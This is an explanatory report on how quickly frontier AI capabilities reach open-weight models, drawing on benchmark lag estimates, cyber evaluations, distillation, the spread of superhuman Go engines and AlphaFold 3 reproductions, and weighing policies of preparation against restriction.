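The group used the same method for public and private tests, so the method can't explain why private tests show a larger gap. The difference is probably because developers of open models leave some benchmark questions in their training data, or adjust their models until the public scores rise. Epoch gives similar reasons for thinking that its own figures understate the gap.

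However, some of the difference may come from the private tests themselves. To protect their questions, testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, and faulty hosting can lower the scores. OpenAI funded one of the private benchmarks, FrontierMath, and has access to most of its problems. Testers also tend to run more closed models than open ones, which gives closed models more chances to pass a threshold early by luck.

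The data are also limited. A reader pointed out that DeepSeek's V4 Pro had no official result on ARC-AGI-2, a private test of abstract reasoning, although a US government center had measured it at 46%. The group agreed that an official score near 46% would add gaps as short as five months, so eight to ten months may be a somewhat high estimate of the gap on private benchmarks. The group speculates that the gap in real work is longer still, because closed developers have more business customers and learn from how those customers use the models.

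Both sets of benchmarks show the gap at its smallest around the release of DeepSeek R1 in January 2025 and growing since. Even so, open models seem to have become more useful in practice. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) claims that nobody did economically valuable work with R1, whereas Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, can do many of the coding tasks for which customers pay closed developers. According to @IT, RedMonk took the leading closed models of November 2025 as its standard for "good enough" and judged that open-weight models reached it between April and July 2026, a lag of five to eight months by a looser but more practical test.

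RedMonk also found that nearly all the strongest open-weight models are now Chinese. Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models, open or closed, had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. That average is about twice the lag it estimated for open-weight models over much the same period, probably because American companies such as Meta made some of the best open models in the early years. When the WeirdML group looked only at Chinese open models, the gap was notably larger than for all open models before July 2024 and about the same afterward.

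### Hacking skills

The UK government's AI Security Institute tested open-weight models on cyberattacks in July 2026. According to its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, they were four to seven months behind the frontier, compared with six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

The low figure comes from 70 short tasks that each test a particular skill, such as finding a flaw in a program. GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February. The high figure comes from simulated company networks that a model has to attack from start to finish. AISI estimates that one 32-step attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far in these networks as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI considers this evidence weaker because it has fewer of these networks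 than short tasks, and because it can't tell whether a model stalls from a lack of hacking skill or from an inability to sustain a long plan.

GLM-5.2 was three to seven months behind, depending on the task it was tested on. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that the model matched GPT-5.4, released 3.4 months earlier, on Artificial Analysis's index.

AISI may have slightly overstated the gap because it did not try to get the best possible performance out of the open models. It also warned that its result doesn't predict whether open models will match GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the closed models from April 2026 that had made some of the largest jumps in cyber skill it had seen. In July, nobody could yet measure how long matching them would take.

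### Newer figures from autumn 2026

In October, Barry reported in Epoch's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3 led the open-weight models on an index of hacking skills and matched the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. That gap is at the top of AISI's range, but the tests differ, so it does not show that the gap had widened since July. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also lists a September test of reasoning about photos of half-built IKEA furniture, on which open-weight models were about seven months behind.

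Broader estimates of the gap were shorter. In September, Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, put it at three to six months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. On 3 December, Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the closed models and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind.

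In June, Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, noted that the gap on Artificial Analysis's index had been shrinking since mid-2024 and that a straight line through it reached zero on 3 December 2026. He didn't believe the extrapolation, because the average gap across 18 separate benchmarks had stayed flat at just under five months. Raschka's three-month figure for that day suggests he was right to doubt it.

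A model can trail the leader by a short time and still score much lower. In late November, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47 on Artificial Analysis's index, 18 points behind the closed leader, Claude Fable 5.2. The gap in June was nine points, but Artificial Analysis changed its methods in between, so the two gaps are not strictly comparable. When closed models leap ahead, the gap in points widens at once, while the lag in months grows only as time passes.

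| Source | Who caught up, and on what | Lag in months | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities | Gopher with GPT-3 | 7 | Clock starts at GPT-3's paper, not its completion |
| Rethink Priorities | OPT-175B with GPT-3 | 23 | May not have matched GPT-3 |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight models, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3.5 (1.1–5.3) | Near ties count as catching up |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight models, January to May 2026 | 4, or 6 without near ties | Open models do worse on private tests |
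| Epoch AI | Models on one consumer card, August 2025 | 6–12 | Small models more likely tuned to benchmarks |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open models on public benchmarks, 2026 | 4–6 | Developers can see the questions |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open models on private benchmarks, 2026 | 8–10 | Some tests favor closed models |
| AISI | Open-weight models on hacking, July 2026 | 4–7 | Few long tasks |
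| Barry | GLM-5.3 on hacking, October 2026 | 6–7 | One kind of skill |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, December 2026 | 3 | One model |

### Distillation

Developers can shorten their lag through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Epoch names it as one reason small models improve so quickly. In January 2025, DeepSeek used the outputs of R1 to train a model with about 33 billion weights, small enough to run on an RTX 5090. The model scored 62% on GPQA-Diamond, the same as OpenAI's o1-mini had scored four months earlier.

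DeepSeek was copying its own model in that case, but the dispute is about developers who distil other companies' closed models without permission. Tom's Hardware reports that many people believe Chinese developers have made much of their progress this way, though several leading ones deny it. After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, the White House stepped up its accusations and suggested sanctions or a ban on American companies using Chinese models.

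Distillation can shorten a lag but cannot by itself remove it, because a developer can distil a model only once it has access to the model's answers. It also works better for some skills than others. AISI and its American counterpart found that Kimi K3 was the best open-weight model yet at hacking but well behind the leading American models, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the shortfall. A plausible reason is that closed models refuse many hacking requests, which leaves a copier with fewer good examples to learn from. This would help to explain why the gap on hacking is often longer than on general indexes.

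Developers of closed models are trying to make distillation harder. Anthropic described stronger defenses in October, and some developers hide their models' step-by-step reasoning. Chinese developers may also have less computing power, because the United States has tightened its rules on renting out advanced chips from data centers elsewhere in Asia. Tom's Hardware estimates that the gap could grow to nine months. This forecast is conditional. None of the lag studies separates the effect of distillation from the effects of better training or more chips.

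### The unreleased frontier

Outsiders can usually test a closed model only after its developer releases it, so most of these measurements start from the release date. The developer may have had the model for months by then. Epoch warns that its estimate of the gap could be too small because leading companies don't always release their most capable models. Its data table lists a Google DeepMind system called AI co-mathematician as unreleased and gives no index score for it.

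GPT-3 and Gopher show how much the choice of dates can matter. Cottier estimated that OpenAI held back the GPT-3 paper for four months and DeepMind held back the Gopher paper for nine, partly to delay wide access to powerful models. DeepMind's lag is seven months counting from OpenAI's publication, but 11 counting from when OpenAI could have published. Someone who relied only on published papers would have measured 19 months, because DeepMind did not publish the Gopher paper until December 2021.

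Developers of open-weight models also hold back their models, which lengthens the measured lag. RedMonk found that the delay between announcing a model and releasing its weights has grown overall, and that the reasons have shifted from safety reviews to business concerns. Meta released Llama 2's weights the day it announced the model, released Llama 3.1's 96 days after announcing it, and never released the weights of a later model, Behemoth.

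As with AlphaGo, the date to use depends on who needs the answer. AISI treats the lag as time for defenders to prepare, using the best closed models, before attackers can run something similar without safeguards. That time starts when defenders get access to the closed model and ends when anyone can download the open weights.

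## Does the Go episode predict how fast frontier AI capabilities spread?

Go engines and language models spread at similar speeds at first. Meta released a model comparable to GPT-3 about 23 months after it, and the first free engines to match AlphaGo's win over Lee Sedol took 24 to 26 months. But since 2023, open-weight models have trailed the closed leaders by less than a year on most measures. The Go episode is useful for forecasting only if similar causes drove the spread in both fields.

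### Why followers catch up and leaders still lead

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, relate an AI model's performance *p* to the money *i* that its developer spends on computing:

$$p = f_a\left(f_h(i)\right)$$

The function *f<sub>h</sub>* converts dollars into computing operations at current hardware prices, and *f<sub>a</sub>* converts operations into performance with current algorithms. Both improve over time. The performance per dollar of machine learning GPUs has doubled about every two years, and between 2012 and 2022 better algorithms halved, every nine months, the computation needed for a given level of image recognition. Training a classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard set of images cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

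Falling costs have two effects. The access effect is that more developers can afford a given level of performance. The performance effect is that a given budget buys more performance, so the developers with the largest budgets also go further. If a large company, a small company and a hobbyist each keep their spending constant, the large company reaches a new capability first, the small company later and the hobbyist last, but by then the large company has reached more advanced ones.

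Pilz and colleagues don't estimate how long this takes, but a rough formula follows from their model. If the cost of reaching a given level halves every *T* months, a follower with a smaller budget gets there after

$$L = T \log_2 \frac{\text{leader's spending}}{\text{follower's spending}}$$

months. Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, cites an estimate by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that the cost of training a model to a given level falls about a thousandfold in five years. That is a halving every six months. By Cottier's estimates, OpenAI spent about eight times as much on GPT-3 as Meta spent on its copy, so the formula gives a lag of 18 months, not far from the actual 23. This is a weak test, because the cost estimates are so uncertain that the formula could give anything from about four months to 30.

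The same formula makes today's short lags look surprising. To stay four months behind, a developer of open models would have to spend about 63% of what the leader had spent. Developers who spend much less must be getting help from elsewhere. They may, for example, learn from published research or train on a stronger model's answers. Pilz and colleagues thought in 2023 that efficiency improvements spread mainly through employees who changed companies.

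### What happened to the two effects in Go

The access effect was very strong in Go. In June 2019, KataGo matched Facebook's ELF OpenGo with about a fiftieth of the computation, about 14 months after Facebook trained its first network. That is equivalent to halving the required computation every two and a half months. At the pace of efficiency gains in image recognition, the same saving would have taken more than four years. Part of the difference is that Facebook was not trying to minimize computation, which makes the saving look larger. KataGo also used features that help only in Go, such as information about ladders.

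The performance effect also appeared in Go, but DeepMind didn't use it. KataGo's third run, on less than a quarter of the computation of Facebook's second run, gained another 700 to 1,000 Elo points. A company that combined KataGo's methods with Facebook's hardware could presumably have gone further. DeepMind retired AlphaGo from competition in May 2017 and had stopped improving it by the end of that year, so followers had a fixed target. An open engine had probably passed AlphaGo Zero by mid-2020.

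Pilz and colleagues offer another reason why followers may close a gap: performance can hit a ceiling. The ceiling is technical if more computation no longer improves the model, and practical if the model still improves but nobody gets much use from the improvement. Their example is a program that recognises a fixed list of voice commands, where better accuracy on other words changes nothing. Once leaders reach either ceiling, the access effect lets everyone else catch up.

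Go programs were not near a technical ceiling in 2020, since KataGo was still gaining hundreds of points. A practical ceiling is more plausible, because an engine that already beats every professional can't do much better against people, and an amateur reviewing a game would hardly notice another 500 points. This may be part of why DeepMind stopped.

The ceiling did not apply to tournaments between engines, where a small lead can win a title. Pilz and colleagues call such cases zero-sum competition and expect leaders to keep dominating them. Go fits this prediction fairly well. Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo were good enough for almost any player by 2018, but Fine Art and Golaxy, which stayed private, kept winning the main events.

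Language models probably have both kinds of use. Models can become good enough at summarising emails that a cheaper one will do. Hacking is closer to an engine tournament, because an attacker's success depends on how good the defender is. Go's ceiling is therefore a poor guide to the capabilities that worry governments most.

### Go and frontier models, feature by feature

The last column of the table gives the direction in which each feature should push Go compared with frontier language models.

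| Feature | Go engines, 2016–2020 | Frontier language models | Go should spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect simulator | The rules settle every game | Only some tasks, such as formal proofs, check themselves | Faster |
| Training data | Self-play generates it | Public text, plus customer data that rivals lack | Faster |
| Clear score | Wins and losses | Many benchmarks that disagree | Faster |
| Cost of training | Up to about a million dollars | Tens of millions or more | Faster |
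| Cost of running | One graphics card | Many data-center chips for the largest models | Faster |
| Published method | Yes, within months | Few details since GPT-4 | Faster |
| Outputs that rivals can copy | Some games and an opening tool | As many answers as a customer pays for | Slower |
| Released weights | A few releases, none by DeepMind | Regular releases by well-funded companies | Slower |
| Reward for catching up | Prestige and small prizes | Paying customers | Slower |
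| Ceiling on value | Close, except in engine tournaments | Distant for many uses | Faster |

At an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, Facebook's first Go training run would have cost about $1.3 million and KataGo's second run about $26,000. Cottier estimates that GPT-3 cost $49 million, and Pilz and colleagues cite a report that GPT-4 cost up to $100 million. A hobbyist with a sponsor could train a superhuman Go engine but not a frontier language model, so the difference in cost matters most for small groups.

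Self-play also gave Go less of an advantage than the table suggests. Nobody had to collect the games, but generating them took nearly all the computation, and Leela Zero's volunteers needed months to produce enough for professional strength. By contrast, text for language models was cheap in GPT-3's time. The simulator helped more by labelling every position with a correct result, however weak the players were.

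Go's clear scoring made it harder for teams that were catching up to look better than they were. Like language models, Go engines had hidden weaknesses, but a team couldn't win a tournament by memorising answers. Open language models lag further on private benchmarks than on public ones, probably in part because their developers tune them to the public questions. Public benchmarks therefore make language-model capabilities appear to spread faster than they do.

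Copying a system from its outputs is much easier with language models than it was with AlphaGo. DeepMind published too few AlphaGo games to train a network on. If it had sold AlphaGo's analysis by the position, a rival could have bought judgements on millions of positions and trained a value network without playing the games. Developers of closed language models sell a similar service, though many forbid customers to use it to train rival models.

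Seven of the ten features should have made superhuman Go play spread faster. But counting them treats all ten as equally important, and the measured lags suggest that the other three matter a lot.

### Go as a forecast

When OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper in May 2020, a forecaster could have used the lags after the Lee Sedol match to predict how long followers would take. The next table compares that forecast with the actual lags, in months.

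| Who catches up | Forecast from Go | Result for GPT-3 | Result for models since 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rich company | 8–12 | 7 (Gopher) | No direct equivalent |
| A small developer | 19–25 | None within 24 | No direct equivalent |
| Anyone who can download a model | 24–26 | 23, or over 30 | 3.5–10 |
| The owner of one home graphics card | 26–39 | Probably over 30 | 6–12 |

The forecast works well for GPT-3. DeepMind's Gopher came slightly sooner than predicted, and Meta's copy came almost exactly when predicted, if it counts as a success. The higher figure in the same cell applies if it doesn't.

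A forecast based on Go would have been too optimistic about small groups. Golaxy, with one investor and a few dozen GPUs, beat the world's best player. But Cottier thought that only well-funded companies and their partners had built models like GPT-3 in the two years after it appeared, and the obvious reason is the cost of training.

For models since 2023, the forecast is instead too long, by a factor of about 2.5 to 7 for people who can download a model and 2 to 6.5 for people with one graphics card. The second error is surprising because a Go engine needs much less computing power to run. Many companies now release strong models, including small ones, whereas Go players got their first superhuman network from a single Facebook research project.

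That project also shows how little evidence the forecast rests on. Facebook's May 2018 release was the first free engine at almost every superhuman level, so several of the Go lags end at the same event and differ only in their starting points. If Facebook had released its network six months later, nearly all of them would have been months longer. A forecaster who looked only at AlphaGo Zero's three-day version would have predicted 6 to 16 months, which is much closer to the recent language-model figures, but had no good reason in 2020 to prefer that row of the table.

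Based on Go, one would also have expected open language models to pass the leader's best published system within about three years. They eventually passed GPT-3, but the closed leaders were still ahead in late 2026. DeepMind had stopped competing in Go, whereas the leading language model developers kept raising their spending.

DeepSeek matched GPT-4 with an open-weight model after about 14 months, even though OpenAI had revealed almost nothing about how it built GPT-4. Anyone who thought superhuman Go play spread because DeepMind published its methods would also have wrongly expected GPT-4 to spread more slowly than GPT-3. This doesn't show that publication is unimportant, because followers had more money by then, knew that large models were worth building, and could buy GPT-4's answers.

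### AlphaFold 3 as a second case

DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chain of amino acids. AlphaFold 3 also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and other molecules. DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company with the same owner, published the method in *Nature* on 8 May 2024, with pseudocode but no working code. According to GEN's *AlphaFold 3 Angst*, scientists could use the system only through a website, which at first accepted ten requests a day.

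More than 1,000 scientists signed a protest letter. It warned that turning the pseudocode into working code would take "months of effort", according to Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024). *Nature* said it weighed biosecurity, among other things, when deciding how much code a paper must include. But one of AlphaFold 3's senior researchers reportedly said the team had consulted more than 50 experts and concluded that the benefits far outweighed the added biosecurity risk. The stronger motive for withholding the code was probably commercial. Understanding AI's *An unlikely ally for open-source protein-folding models* reports that DeepMind's head of AI science told *Nature* the company had to balance access for scientists against Alphabet's plans for drug discovery.

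After the outcry, DeepMind promised to release the model for academic use within six months, and it did. *AlphaFold 3 source code released today* (Goddard, 2024) reports that the code came out on 11 November for non-commercial use only, and that users had to apply for the weights. Other groups had started without waiting for the release.

| Date | Months after the paper | Release | Strength compared with AlphaFold 3 |
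|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 4 | Chai-1, by the company Chai Discovery | Generally weaker on immune-system proteins |
| November 2024 | 6 | Boltz-1, by a group at MIT | Level by its makers' account, weaker in an outside test |
| June 2025 | 13 | Boltz-2 | Slightly weaker |
| October 2025 | 17 | OpenFold3-preview, by an academic consortium | Preview of an unfinished model |
| 5 February 2026 | 21 | Protenix-v1, by the Chinese company ByteDance | Better by its makers' account |

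The letter's forecast was right, since working copies took four to six months. Wohlwend, Corso and colleagues (2025), in *Boltz-1 Democratizing Biomolecular Interaction Modeling*, started from the method in DeepMind's supplementary material. They write that training AlphaFold 3 took about four times as much computing time as training their model. Boltz-1's licence also allowed drug companies to use it, which DeepMind's did not. Facebook also took about six months to release ELF OpenGo after the AlphaGo Zero paper, though this may be a coincidence.

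Matching AlphaFold 3's quality took longer. *Benchmarking AlphaFold and related deep learning approaches* compared it with Boltz-1 and Chai-1 on three kinds of complex involving antibodies and T-cell receptors, using 100 predicted structures per complex. AlphaFold 3 generally did better on all three. *Analysing open-source protein folding models for nanobody binding prediction* describes Boltz-2 as still slightly behind AlphaFold 3. On its PyPI project page, *Protenix*, ByteDance claims that Protenix-v1 was the first fully open model to beat AlphaFold 3 with the same training data cutoff, model scale and computation per prediction.

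Outside tests later supported some claims of this kind. Tamarind Bio's *The Open Models that Outperform AlphaFold3* compared newer open models with AlphaFold 3 on predicting how antibodies bind their targets. On 172 binding sites, AlphaFold 3's success rate was 47.9%, and models from three groups scored between 67% and 76%. On a harder set, two groups' models stayed ahead by about four to seven points, but ByteDance's newer Protenix-v2 fell slightly behind. Tamarind Bio offers these models to its customers and used published figures for AlphaFold 3 instead of running it again. The large gap on the first set is still hard to dismiss, but the smaller gaps on the second could partly be due to chance.

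So a freely usable copy took about six months to appear, and reaching equal quality took 13 to 21 months, or somewhat more. These lags are closer to those in Go than to the recent ones for language models.

This happened without a simulator or self-play. Laboratories have to determine protein structures by experiment, which can take months, and the public archive holds only about 200,000. DeepMind trained AlphaFold 3 partly on tens of millions of AlphaFold 2's predictions. OpenFold, the consortium in the table, had to generate a similar collection, and its founder put the cost at around $15 million. Boltz-1 used about 270,000 structures that OpenFold had already released. Fast copying evidently doesn't require the simulator and self-play that Go allowed, at least when the method is public and earlier releases supply part of the data.

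Withholding the weights also gave rivals customers. Drug companies did not want to depend on Google, so they helped pay for OpenFold. Its computing cost roughly $17 million, which was cheap when shared among dozens of members. Go had no comparable group of paying users. In November 2026, *Same Seed, Different Top Prediction* (2026) noted that AlphaFold 3's weights were still available only from Google DeepMind, but by then many scientists no longer needed them.

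This time the leader also kept working on the problem. On 10 February 2026, five days after ByteDance released Protenix-v1, Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced IsoDDE and claimed that it went beyond AlphaFold 3. The company kept the system private, and its 27-page report gave little idea of how to build something similar, according to Scientific American. Go never provided a case like this, in which rivals know the result but not the method. Tamarind Bio compared open models with AlphaFold 3, not with IsoDDE, so its tests don't show whether rivals are catching up with the newer system.

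### The case for preparation

Some people conclude from such cases that nobody can stop powerful AI from spreading, because computing gets cheaper and techniques are simple once someone has found them. They think governments should use the time between invention and spread to prepare. Kembery argues more narrowly that many current rules are based on the idea that dangerous models need huge, visible amounts of computing, an assumption that small or decentralised models could undermine.

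The Go episode supports Kembery's point quite well. A regulator who watched only the largest training runs would have noticed Facebook's 2,000 GPUs but probably not the 28 with which KataGo matched Facebook's program a year later. A fixed compute threshold can therefore work when a capability is new and fail soon afterwards.

Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, add that users can make a weaker model perform like a stronger one by letting it compute for longer. They cite a small open model from the Qwen family that matched OpenAI's larger o3-mini this way. Go engines showed the same trade-off earlier. If doubling the search adds about 150 Elo points, as it did for KataGo's 2019 network, a network 300 points weaker can catch up by searching four times as long. Controls on the strongest models therefore give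 less protection than the gap between models suggests. Goemans and colleagues recommend strengthening society's ability to cope with misuse, alongside controls on models.

DeepMind published its methods and encouraged others to build strong programs, so the lag in Go shows how fast a capability spreads with the leader's help. The episode doesn't support the stronger claim that spread is unstoppable, which would need a case in which a leader tried to prevent it and failed.

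The argument also holds only if people use the time they are given. The response to cheating in Go is discouraging. A Korean site raised the alarm in March 2017, but the advice to tighten Europe's online rules came only with the Metta appeal more than a year later. Cheating at a board game is a small harm, and governments might act faster on a larger one. But if they planned by the Go record, they would have less time than they expected, because home users waited 26 to 39 months for match-level Go engines but only 6 to 12 months for language models.

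### The case for restriction

Pilz and colleagues also favor preparation, but argue it may not be enough for every capability. Some technologies may help attackers much more than defenders. For example, a very good protein predictor might not find a cure for a toxin that someone designed with a slightly weaker one. For such cases, they want governments to prepare ways to limit spread and developers to share model weights only with responsible researchers, because nobody can take published weights back. They also discuss a joint pause in development, which works best while few groups have the capability.

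This position assumes that withholding something delays its spread, and some evidence supports that. By withholding AlphaGo Zero's weights, DeepMind probably delayed superhuman play on home computers by about six months. Scientists waited about as long for a reproduction of AlphaFold 3 that companies could use, and longer for one as good as the original. In both cases DeepMind had published the method. It is uncertain whether keeping the method secret as well would add much delay. Rivals did not match AlphaGo Master in the nine and a half months before DeepMind explained it, but they may have been waiting for the paper.

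Restriction also requires every capable group to hold back, and in Go some did not. Fine Art and Golaxy stayed private, but Facebook published its network, which was enough to give everyone superhuman play. Tencent also released PhoenixGo. The number of groups able to release such a network would have grown quickly, given how fast the cost of training fell.

However, a strong Go engine was harmless, so these companies' only reason to keep it from the public was commercial advantage. Their decisions are weak evidence of what they would do with a model that could help someone make a weapon. Advocates of restriction can learn from the Go episode that many groups would have to agree, but not whether they would.

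Defenders may not need to stop the spread if they have stronger models than attackers do. Pilz and colleagues suggest that leaders could use such models to find security flaws before attackers find them. This requires the leader to stay ahead and to let defenders benefit from the lead. DeepMind did neither in Go. It let players study AlphaGo's games and openings but never let them run AlphaGo Zero, and the engines they eventually used at home came from its imitators.
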